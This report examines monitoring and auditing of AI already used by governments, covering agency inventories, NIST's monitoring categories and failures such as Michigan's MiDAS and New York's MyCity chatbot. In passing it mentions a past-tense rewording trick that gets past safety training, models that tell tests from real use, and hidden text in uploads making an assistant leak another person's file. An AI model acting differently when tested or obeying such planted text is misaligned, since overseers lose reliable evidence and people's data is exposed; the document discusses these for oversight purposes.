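# Monitoring and auditing AI systems already in use in government services

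## AI already in government use, and what tests before release leave unknown

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in ordinary administrative work. Tax authorities use it to choose returns for examination, benefit offices to flag doubtful claims, employment services to match people with vacancies, and office staff to write and summarise. Monitoring and auditing these systems means finding out how often they go wrong on real cases, for whom, and whether anyone notices. Much AI testing happens before release, at a company or in a laboratory. An agency that relies on that testing alone can run a system for years without knowing its error rate on real cases.

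The systems come in four broad kinds. A risk score rates people or cases by the estimated chance of some outcome. COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system, rates how likely a defendant is to offend again. A matching or search tool takes a description of a need and returns a ranked list. For example, an employment service might enter a jobseeker's work history and get back the ten vacancies that seem to fit best. A public chatbot answers questions from the public. The US government launched one, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. According to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026), it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits and eligibility, but cannot yet file an application. A general-purpose assistant helps staff with a wide range of tasks. A caseworker might use it to draft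 a letter or summarise a medical file.

Errors look different in each of these systems. If a tool scores someone as likely to offend and they never do, an auditor can look for that outcome. A bad job match is harder to see because the jobseeker never learns about the vacancy the tool left out. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may not apply for a benefit, and then the agency has no case to review. Nobody has written a full list of the tasks a staff assistant is used for, so nobody can have tested them all.

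### The parties and the terms

The agency is the public body that uses the system and remains responsible for the service. The vendor sells it the system. The vendor may in turn rely on a model provider, the company that trains and updates the underlying model. For America.gov, the US government is the agency and Google is its technology partner. However, Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reported the project leader's statement that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok had both assisted in the site's development. It is unclear from that statement which model writes a given answer, or who would have to fix it.

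The affected person, whose tax return or claim goes through the system, may never learn that one was involved. The auditor may work for the agency, a regulator or a hired firm, or may work independently. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by how much of the system they can see. Internal teams usually have "white-box" access to the model's internals and training data. Outside researchers and users have "black-box" access, so they can only put something in and look at what comes out. Hired auditors and regulators often fall in between, with documents and some controlled access. Although users and outside researchers have the least access, they often run into behaviour that never appeared in a controlled test.

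An AI system is in service when an agency uses it for real work, including in a pilot that handles real cases. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, offers GOV.UK Chat inside its mobile app. Its *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) describes the chatbot as experimental and the app as a beta version, but the chatbot is in service because members of the public ask it real questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system goes into "at least partial working operation".

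Pre-release evaluation is testing a model or product before deployment. Post-deployment monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use. An audit is a bounded examination against stated criteria that produces evidence and findings.

Researchers do not use "monitoring" and "auditing" consistently. Rao and colleagues count any kind of measurement after deployment as monitoring, and one participant at their workshops asked how monitoring differed from an audit. Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditing" for continuous statistical checks on whether a system is breaking set limits. The distinction is useful to an agency because monitoring produces a series of numbers and sometimes an alarm, while an audit produces findings that a named official has to answer.

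A capability audit is narrower still. It tests what a system in service can and cannot do on the agency's own tasks, as the agency has configured it. To test an AI assistant used by staff, an auditor might take two hundred closed benefit claims for which experienced staff have already established the correct outcome (the ground truth) without the assistant's help. The auditor then gives the assistant those files, with the same permissions and connected documents that caseworkers have, and records which tasks it does reliably, which it does badly, and which it should never be given.

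### Two ways for an audit to come late

People often complain that audits of government AI come too late. They can mean that an audit comes after the agency has decided to deploy the system, or after officials have used the system in decisions about people.

Take the decision to deploy first. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two AI projects in a large national school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, as a health screen. The other analyses recordings of pupils reading aloud and gives a risk score for learning difficulties. Both worked well enough technically, and both then stalled for reasons that no accuracy test would have turned up. The photograph project had an early model within two months, but it needed more than six further months to get approval and access for collecting data at additional schools. For the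 speech project, internal reviewers wanted a good deal settled before any wider rollout:

- limits on who could see the risk scores
- a comparison with the screening that schools already did
- a route for referring children whom the score picked out
- rules on consent and on how long to keep recordings
- a monitoring procedure

Legara and colleagues argue that this kind of review is most useful before wider rollout, while the team can still pause, redesign the system, narrow its scope or put off expansion. They offer the two projects as illustrations and do not claim to have validated a method. But their point about timing hardly depends on a large sample. A reviewer who asks "who will see the child after the score flags her?" in month three can hold up the rollout. By year two, the agency has a contract, trained staff and a public announcement, all of which take money or effort to undo.

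COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is the best-known example of a tool whose errors were measured only after officials had used its scores. The news organisation ProPublica investigated the scores and argued that they had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated a larger share of Black defendants as high risk. An auditor can't calculate that rate until it is known who reoffended, so some delay is inevitable when the score is already in use. An agency can avoid this by first running a new score alongside the old procedure, without showing anyone the results, until the outcomes are known, but it has to plan this before launch.

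The dispute that followed is why the definition of an audit includes "stated criteria". The developer of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to about the same rate of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that both sides could defend their conclusions with the same data because each used a different definition of fairness. If the criteria for the system had been written down beforehand, an auditor could at least have determined whether the system met them.

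The two kinds of lateness don't always occur together. A small school pilot that scores real children is early enough to inform the decision on national rollout, but too late for any child it has already mislabelled, so somebody has to go back and correct those children's records. An agency that has signed a five-year contract but not switched the system on has committed money and reputation without yet harming anyone, and somebody there has to be willing to delay or cancel.

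### What a test before release cannot show

Pre-release evaluation lets an agency compare products and catch gross failures cheaply, before they reach the public. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. For a government office, this gap has at least five parts.

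Tests before release do not fully show how a model will handle an agency's own cases. Developers mostly test on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and a model can sometimes reach the right option by a shortcut that would not help it with a claimant's letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers over the course of more than 300,000 real interactions. It also notes that models do worse in languages that were rare in their training data, and that just rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Many people write to a benefits office in a second language, under stress, about circumstances that test designers did not anticipate.

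Tests of a model before release also leave unknown how its settings and connected data will affect its performance. Agencies rarely buy a bare model. Someone has written instructions for it, linked it to document stores, set its permissions and perhaps adjusted its tone. An official can learn very little from Gemini's benchmark score about whether America.gov finds the right page among 29,000 sources, or an outdated one. Even a change in tone can matter. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers gave language models additional training to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. An instruction to use a friendly tone changes a model less deeply than additional training does, so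 an agency should not expect an effect that large from an instruction alone. It should still check for one, because a public service would want its AI system to sound friendly.

Staff behaviour is harder still to test in advance. The effect of a risk score on a claimant depends on the caseworker who reads it. Some caseworkers will ignore the score, and others will show automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Legara and colleagues warn that human review can become nominal when there are too few qualified reviewers, so that a person still clicks "approve" but no longer really checks. A vendor's demonstration cannot reveal this because it does not show the agency's own staff working under a heavy caseload. Staff may also use tools the agency has not approved. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the problem of employees who put work questions to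 AI services on their personal accounts, which the employer cannot see.

The fourth part is variation between runs. A generative model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain question about eligibility wrong one time in twenty, at random. A tester who asks it once has a 5 per cent chance of catching the error. Asking ten times raises that chance to only about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and it takes 59 attempts to raise it above 95 per cent. If 10,000 people ask the question in a year, about 500 of them get the wrong answer. A conventional risk score usually does not have this problem, because the same inputs produce the same score.

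Finally, AI systems and the cases they handle change after testing. The America.gov chatbot is an unusually quick example. Soon after launch, it contradicted several of President Trump's political claims. A day later, it had stopped answering some political questions, according to New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). For those questions, results from a test the week before launch would have been out of date after about a day of public use. Outsiders cannot tell whether a change like this comes from new instructions, a filter or an update to the model. Vendors also add features to products that agencies already use, and the cases change as laws, prices and people's habits do. On security, NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a move to continuous monitoring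 and updating.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes their behavior in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in a government office.

Better testing before launch can reduce some of these unknowns. An agency can insist that tests use its own closed cases and its own configuration, and can repeat each question many times. This would be close to an early capability audit, and would answer a good part of the objection about cases, settings and random variation. It would show much less about how staff will behave after months of using the system, and nothing about the effects of later changes, so someone has to keep measuring both after launch.

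### Six things to measure

In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues describe what to measure and divide monitoring into six categories. The definitions in the table follow theirs. The last column gives examples of questions an agency could ask.

| Category | What it measures | A question for an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Of the claims that the score flags, does the same share turn out to be wrong as six months ago? |
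| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | How many chatbot sessions broke off last month, and at what point? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality and transparency of what they get | How often do caseworkers change a draft before they send it? |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Can text hidden in an uploaded document make the assistant reveal someone else's file? |
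| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and internal rules | Does the matching tool keep jobseekers' data for longer than the law allows? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects further downstream | Have fewer people with poor English applied since the chatbot replaced the telephone line? |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A caseworker who accepts every flag is a human-factors problem, but also a functionality problem if the flags are wrong, and quite possibly a compliance problem if the law requires a human decision. An agency can still use the list to find what it has left out. Its IT department will probably watch whether the service is up, since its existing tools already do that, but it can easily be nobody's job to check whether caseworkers still read the drafts. Vadlamani and colleagues have since adopted the six categories, with slightly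 different names, as targets for audits, so an agency can use one list for both monitoring and auditing.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 to develop the categories. The first group included 33 specialists from federal agencies, the second 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the third 157 participants from a consortium that NIST runs. These figures add up to 216, but the same appendix also gives a total of more than 250, and the acknowledgements list about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also read 87 papers. It started with 23 and found the rest through their references and participants' suggestions, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into themes, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same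 headings.

Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of what the papers covered, while security was more prominent in the papers. Operational and compliance monitoring got less attention in both. Rao and colleagues suggest that the difference could mean researchers have neglected human factors, which seems plausible. That gap would be a problem for a public agency, because its staff and the people it serves are part of the system, and no vendor can test that part for it.

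Some obstacles came up whatever people were trying to monitor, the most basic being a shortage of trusted methods. Participants said that they lacked standards to measure against, that it was often unclear what to track, and that nobody had told them what to do once a number looked wrong. Good measures also tend to be specific to a use. The share of flagged claims that turn out to be wrong can't be used to assess a chatbot, so an agency with all four kinds of system needs several sets of measures and probably several sets of people who understand them. Thorough monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because the surest way to find bad chatbot answers is to read the conversations, which contain people's debts, illnesses and addresses.

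Participants also complained of limited visibility. Each company in the chain sees only its own part, much of the relevant information is proprietary, and vendors' documents may not cover what a monitor needs. Participants said that vendors released new features faster than agencies and companies could work out how to monitor them, and that human reviewers could not keep up as the number of users grew. Organisations have little incentive to report their own incidents. One participant said that a field study can take months to get approval, even when it is exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. Monitoring also costs money and requires staff who are hard to hire. One of the papers in the review found that many federal agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms.

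These findings are expert opinions, which Rao and colleagues collected, organised and presented as such. The team did not test any monitoring method, so an agency cannot learn from the publication how many errors a given scheme would catch, or whether monthly checks would work as well as daily ones. The number of remarks on a topic shows how much people talk about it, which may have little to do with how much harm it causes. The team made no recordings and took its quotations from notes and chat logs. The appendix names eight departments and offices that took part in the federal workshop, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, but not the Treasury, which houses the tax service, or the Social Security Administration. The research focuses on generative AI. The team considers its concepts relevant to other types, but an agency mainly concerned with an older risk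 score should expect to adapt them somewhat.

None of this makes the list of obstacles wrong. People with quite different jobs described similar problems, and the published literature largely agrees with them. NIST's later work has not closed the gaps either. In May 2026 it held another workshop, on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists monitoring, the collection of evidence and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that US federal documents now use for AI in general. The centre behind the 2025 workshops has changed its name to match, and appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation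 and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

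## Finding out which systems are in use

An auditor can't test a system they don't know about, so an audit of an agency's AI starts with an inventory, a list of the agency's AI uses (also called a register when published). Errors in the inventory carry over into later work. In 2024 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, scheduled some of its AI reviews by the deployment dates in its inventory, and some of those dates were wrong. The IRS might have missed a federal deadline if the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had not noticed. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), details how a large agency's inventory can go wrong.

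Inventories usually count "use cases", each of which is one application of AI to a particular need, but it can be unclear what counts as one use case. The IRS had a single entry for a tool that helped pick tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use the same tool to pick returns that look non-compliant. GAO wanted separate entries, because the tool now affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed, since the goal was similar each time. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* lets agencies treat a general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot as one complex use or as several. Two agencies with the same software can therefore report different totals.

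### Four ways to build the list

The simplest method is to ask staff. The IRS did this through agency-wide requests in October 2024 and August 2025. Australia's Finance Department requires staff to register certain uses that involve personal or sensitive information, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. Asking works only if staff know that they have AI and that the rule covers it. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me, a contractor, was using AI to verify taxpayers' identities. Declarations can also come very late. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it in the inventory until June 2025. Staff also have a reason not to report improper use, such as pasting case notes into a personal chatbot account.

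Procurement records are the next place to look, since about 80 per cent of the IRS's AI uses involved a contract. Officials can search contracts for terms such as "machine learning", but procurement staff told GAO that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology. As of May 2025, the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents. GAO recommended that the IRS identify all existing contracts involving AI, and noted that the agency already had contract-management software with an AI search function. A contract search will miss free tools, systems that staff built themselves, and anything a vendor added after signing.

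An IT department can use software and network logs to find AI tools that nobody declared, by checking which programs are on staff computers and which outside AI services the office network contacts. It usually can't tell from these logs whether a caseworker asked a chatbot for a synonym or for a decision on a claim. It also can't see AI use on private phones with mobile data, because that traffic doesn't pass through the office network. If a vendor runs a model on its own servers and sends back only a score, the traffic looks like any other exchange of data.

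The last method is to check for AI features in products the agency already owns. Some IRS officials, for instance, have AI meeting summaries in Microsoft Teams. Someone has to read the vendor's release notes for each product, see which features are switched on, and repeat this after each major update. The check misses features that the vendor has not described as AI. Licence records help a little. The US Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a second spreadsheet of estimated licence counts, which gives a rough idea of how many people could be using a kind of tool, but not what they do with it.

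An agency that has built two lists separately can estimate how many systems are missing from both, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose staff declare 80 systems and a search of contracts finds 50, including 32 that staff declared. Staff therefore declared 64 per cent of the systems that the search found. If they declared the same share of all systems, the total is 80 ÷ 0.64 = 125. The two lists together contain 98, so about 27 are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that staff are as likely to declare a system the search misses as one it finds. When nobody realises that a product contains AI, staff won't declare it and the contract may not mention it either.

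### What each entry should contain

A name and a contact person are enough to start a register entry, but an auditor needs more information to plan a test. The table lists eight useful fields and compares them with two real schemes. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* sets the minimum fields for Australian agencies' internal registers. The Canadian column follows the description of Canada's public register in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026).

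| Field | Why an auditor needs it | Australia (internal) | Canada (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose the criteria for a test | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | To know who must answer the findings | Name and email address | Organisation only |
| Vendor | To know whom to ask for documents | Product name, if there is one | Yes |
| Model version | To tell whether an old test still applies | No | No |
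| Stage | To separate live systems from plans | Yes | Yes |
| People affected | To judge how much harm an error could do | No | No, only the system's users |
| Role in the decision | To see whether a person decides, and when | Only as a broad usage pattern | No |
| Date of last test | To find systems that nobody has checked lately | Date of last impact assessment | No |

The missing model version matters most for systems built on another company's model. If the provider updates the model in March, an accuracy figure from January may no longer hold, and nobody reading either list would know. Australia's assessment date is useful, but officials can update an impact assessment without testing the system on any cases.

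### The IRS inventory

The IRS reported 10 AI uses in August 2022, and by June 2025 its internal inventory listed 126 active ones. Most of the increase came from 84 uses begun in the previous three years. But the other 42 were already under way when the agency published its list of 10, so that list left out most of the AI uses it had at the time. Officials told GAO that the rules on what to include had changed over time and that explaining them across the agency had been slow.

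Of the IRS's 126 AI uses, 49 were in operation and 77 were in development. The share in operation varied widely by type of work, with 17 of 24 in taxpayer services, 18 of 43 in tax compliance and fraud detection, and 14 of 59 in internal efficiency. An auditor looking for errors that have already reached taxpayers would start with the 49, but should also check whether the other 77 were classified correctly. The IRS counted a stage called "implementation and assessment" as development, but a tool that staff are trying out on real cases at that stage is already in service.

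The number of uses is a poor measure of how many people they affect. Thirteen of the taxpayer-service entries were voice bots or chatbots, which together handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. A one-line entry such as "fraud detection" also wouldn't show whether a person reviews a decision before the system acts on it. In most of the compliance and fraud uses, the AI gives a score or recommendation and an official decides what to do. GAO found two that act without a person reviewing the decision first. One of them pauses a refund when a return looks like identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards.

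More than half of the list, 65 uses, fell outside public reporting. The IRS had marked 46 as sensitive, 10 as exempt research projects and 9 as both. It could have published the other 61, but only 25 of them appeared in the inventory that the Treasury, its parent department, released in January 2026. Officials said that the Treasury or the staff responsible had asked to withhold some of the others. By coincidence, the Treasury's inventory also contained 61 IRS uses, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, but most of them were different. In a companion to its report, GAO (2026) published details of 57 uses from the June 2025 inventory, compared with the 25 that the Treasury had published.

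Some tools were missing even from the internal inventory. The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had several contracted AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases, and as of June 2025 it had listed none of them. Officials said federal instructions had been unclear about commercial tools, and an entry might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. To address the secrecy concern, GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory, with the details in a separate, restricted one. That seems right, because the agency's own checks will also miss a tool that is completely unlisted. The unit said it planned to submit seven more uses.

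GAO found at least one fault in 62 of the IRS inventory's entries. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage. The team in charge of the inventory had lost over three-quarters of its staff, and in early 2025 it suspended its quality reviews. It began accepting partial entries because it considered them better than none. This is reasonable for an auditor, who can start asking questions with just a name and a contact, provided somebody fills in the rest later. The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy is more specific about contracted and sensitive AI.

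GAO found the missing tools by reading documents, drawing on its earlier audits and interviewing the officials responsible. It did not search the whole agency, so nobody knows how many other uses are unlisted.

### What governments publish

The US Office of Management and Budget combines agencies' public lists into one federal inventory. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the 2025 edition, published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. The rest include plans and retired systems, so the total is about twice the number of uses that could be affecting anyone.

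Its growth rate is just as easy to misread. Global Government Forum reported a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives a later count of 2,133 for that year, which makes the rise 69 per cent. More than a quarter of that increase came from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that actual use had not changed much, and that the agency had begun to include research and development projects it had not reported before (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

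The federal inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also allows agencies to certify that they have certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial products instead of listing each one. They must still list any high-impact use, meaning one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that over 85 per cent of entries for deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies also omit the permanent identification numbers that would let a reader follow an entry from year to year, so a renamed system can look like a new one.

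Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025, listing 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues analysed all the entries. They counted them by stage, developer, intended users and use of personal data, then sorted the written descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion left to staff. One researcher sorted the descriptions first, and all four then discussed the results. They did not calculate how often independent readers would agree on the sorting, so the counts are firmer evidence than the interpretations.

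About 86 per cent of the systems in the register were for government employees. About 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent in production. Nearly a quarter of entries did not specify the data involved, and few explained how staff learn to interpret the output or spot a failure. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost no information on how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag suggests a search or requires one.

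Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications, does not appear by name in the register, even though critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may be listed under another name. More than 150 federal bodies have no entries, and a reader cannot tell which of them use no AI and which have not reported it. The study examined only the register and did not test the systems or watch anyone use them.

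Australia does not publish a national list of individual uses of AI. Each agency that its policy covers must publish a transparency statement, a general account of how it uses AI. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) describes a search for these statements that began in August 2025, six months after the deadline, and eventually collected 110. Fourteen of those agencies stated that they did not use AI, and the researchers could not tell whether another five did. They found no statement for a further 30 bodies that the policy might cover. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the scheme, considered all 92 bodies on its own list compliant, including one that had ceased operations in 2014.

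The Digital Transformation Agency has since published a central list of links, *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), last updated on 26 March, but it does not check whether the statements are accurate. Under its *Strategy and oversight*, government agencies must also create more detailed internal registers, which will not be public. They must do so by 15 December 2026, 12 months after the current policy took effect, and share the registers with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

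Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish algorithm registers, and Britain and the Netherlands now have national ones. The registers differ so much in what they count that one may list more systems than another only because its reporting rules are broader.

### Whether a register makes an agency answerable

Supporters of registers rightly argue that the public can't hold an agency to account for a system it doesn't know about. Even a brief disclosure can give people something specific to ask. According to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page, the Australian department disclosed in September 2026 that it uses AI to turn scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into machine-readable text. The tracker is a website that uses language models to summarise changes in such disclosures. The department added that staff check the text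 against the original before making any decision. An applicant, a journalist or a member of parliament can now ask how often those checks find a mistake.

However, nobody has to answer questions about the inventories. The US Treasury Secretary told Congress in 2025 that an "AI boom" would help the IRS improve tax collection. When FedScoop searched the IRS entries in the January 2026 inventory for "collections", it found nothing, although the 2024 list had included a collections chatbot. The Treasury had not replied to FedScoop's request for comment by the time of publication. FedScoop could spot the gap by comparing the two lists, but couldn't tell whether the IRS had dropped the chatbot, renamed it or just stopped reporting it.

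Agencies can also follow the rules while revealing little. Australia's Treasury states that members of the public do not deal directly with its AI, or feel significant effects from it, "without human intervention". Weatherall and colleagues point out that this could mean the public never deals with its AI, that the effects are minor, or that the effects are significant but a person is involved. Nineteen of the 110 statements repeat or paraphrase the same official wording. The researchers blame the drafting of the standard and recommend separate questions about contact with the public, significant effects and fully automated decisions. They add that the policy sets no penalty for non-compliance and that a court is unlikely to enforce it.

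Das and colleagues also argue that a register can give the appearance of accountability while leaving people no way to challenge a decision. Their evidence supports the claim about missing information better than the claim about appearances, because they did not study how the public or officials respond to the register. The missing information is still a serious problem, since a traveller who reads the entry for Fuzzy Search will not learn whether it flagged them, how often its flags are wrong, or where to complain. GAO learned much more at the IRS because it could see the internal inventory and question the people responsible for it. An auditor with similar access should compare the internal list with the public one and look first at live systems that appear only on the internal list.

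## How systems fail in service

An auditor can use an inventory to find the systems to examine, but the problems to check for depend on the failure mode, which is the particular way a system, or the process around it, produces wrong or harmful results. An agency should plan for at least ten failure modes, and four public cases illustrate most of them.

One of the four systems, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), looked for fraud in unemployment claims by following simple if-then rules that people had written. The other three involve machine learning, in which software works out patterns from examples. They are the facial recognition search that UK police run against custody photographs, New York City's MyCity chatbot, and the AI tools that transcribe and summarise British social workers' conversations. An auditor can read a written rule and see what is wrong with it, but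 mostly has to test a learned model. Although its rules could be read, MiDAS, the simplest of the four systems, did the most documented harm.

### A target that misses the real aim

Agencies often want to find something that no database records, so they build a system that looks for something easier to detect. In Michigan, a finding of fraud requires that the claimant caused an overpayment through an intentional and material false statement or omission. Michigan's MiDAS system had no way to establish intent, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit that claimants brought over the system.

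MiDAS sent a questionnaire to people whose records contained a discrepancy. If a claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system determined that they had committed fraud. It did the same if they explained their claim by choosing certain options from a list, such as "I needed the money", even if they had denied giving false information on purpose.

The state later re-examined these findings. In most of the cases it reversed, people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). So MiDAS had often been right about the overpayment, but the penalty, which could be four times that amount, depended on intent.

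A system that learns from examples can have the same fault. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using past admissions as its examples. The school presumably wanted applicants who would become good doctors, but the program reproduced the choices of earlier selectors, who had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background.

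Tests before release tend to miss a bad target because testers score the system against that same target. MiDAS would have passed such a test because it reliably sent fraud notices to people who had not replied. Once a system is in use, the first sign of a bad target may be that appeals keep succeeding on the same point, but few people appeal. Of about 67,700 Michigan fraud cases from the period, 4,955, or 7 per cent, had gone through an appeal before the state's review.

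### Faulty or outdated input

MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' wage reports. When an employer reported only a total for the quarter, the system divided it by 13 and assumed the claimant had earned that much every week. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would record $500 for each of the 13 weeks. The person would then appear to have concealed work during the eight weeks of honest claims.

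Income averaging accounted for 72 per cent of 6,872 reversed fraud determinations described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically, relied on similar averaging.

Some people were also found to have committed fraud because notices went to old addresses and they didn't reply. MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, so it sent letters to people who had long since stopped claiming and might have moved. It kept sending letters to addresses from which mail had already been returned. Claimants who had chosen to go paperless got an email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud.

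Photographs can be poor input too. Police inspectors found that some users of the UK facial search had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In Scotland, poor images limited the match rate to 2 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches*.

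The first signs of these faults are often mundane, such as returned mail or a column of blank fields. Michigan's Auditor General criticised the agency's handling of undeliverable mail in July 2015, a month before the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. Testing before deployment may miss such faults, because a vendor's test set is unlikely to contain six-year-old addresses and laboratory tests usually use photographs from known sources.

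### Drift and unannounced changes

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in the relation between those cases and the correct answers. For example, a fraud score might count having three employers in one quarter as a warning sign. If short-term work becomes common, the score will flag more honest people even though the software hasn't changed. A new law can cause drift overnight. When the minimum wage goes up, a chatbot that still gives last year's figure will give employers bad advice.

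An agency may first see drift as a slow change in the share of cases flagged, or a fall in the share of flags that turn out to be right. Tests before launch can't include cases that don't exist yet. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the unsolved problems of monitoring, and none of the four cases provides a measured example. Drift may be more common than this suggests, because agencies seldom measure it.

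A change by the vendor or model provider usually alters a system's behavior suddenly rather than gradually. The America.gov chatbot's sudden refusals of some political questions show what such a change can look like from outside. The agency that ran New York's MyCity chatbot kept updating the data behind it, which made it harder to tell whether a different answer came from an update or from the model's ordinary randomness.

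A system needs to be tested again after an update, even one that improves it. The UK police facial recognition search got a new algorithm version in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false matches for women than for men. The Home Office knew about that update and could test it, but if a vendor changes a hosted model without telling anyone, the agency has no reason to test it again.

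### Confident false answers and invented text

A language model writes text that is likely to follow from its instructions and sources. Its wrong answers can be just as fluent as its right ones. New York launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts some of the results. The chatbot suggested that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal.

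The city added warnings, corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would take. It was still unreliable almost two years later, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When the auditors asked about business rubbish disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. It also failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. The auditors pointed out that this inconsistency could be worse for people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

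The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, replied that more than 95 per cent of its answers were accurate and that only about 2.25 per cent drew negative feedback. The auditors disputed both figures:

- The office had left some questions out when it calculated accuracy. With every question counted, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 per cent. The office's own rate also left out answers that it had classed as having "Room for Improvement".
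- The feedback figure assumed that everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. That is 2.3 per cent of questions or 71 per cent of ratings.

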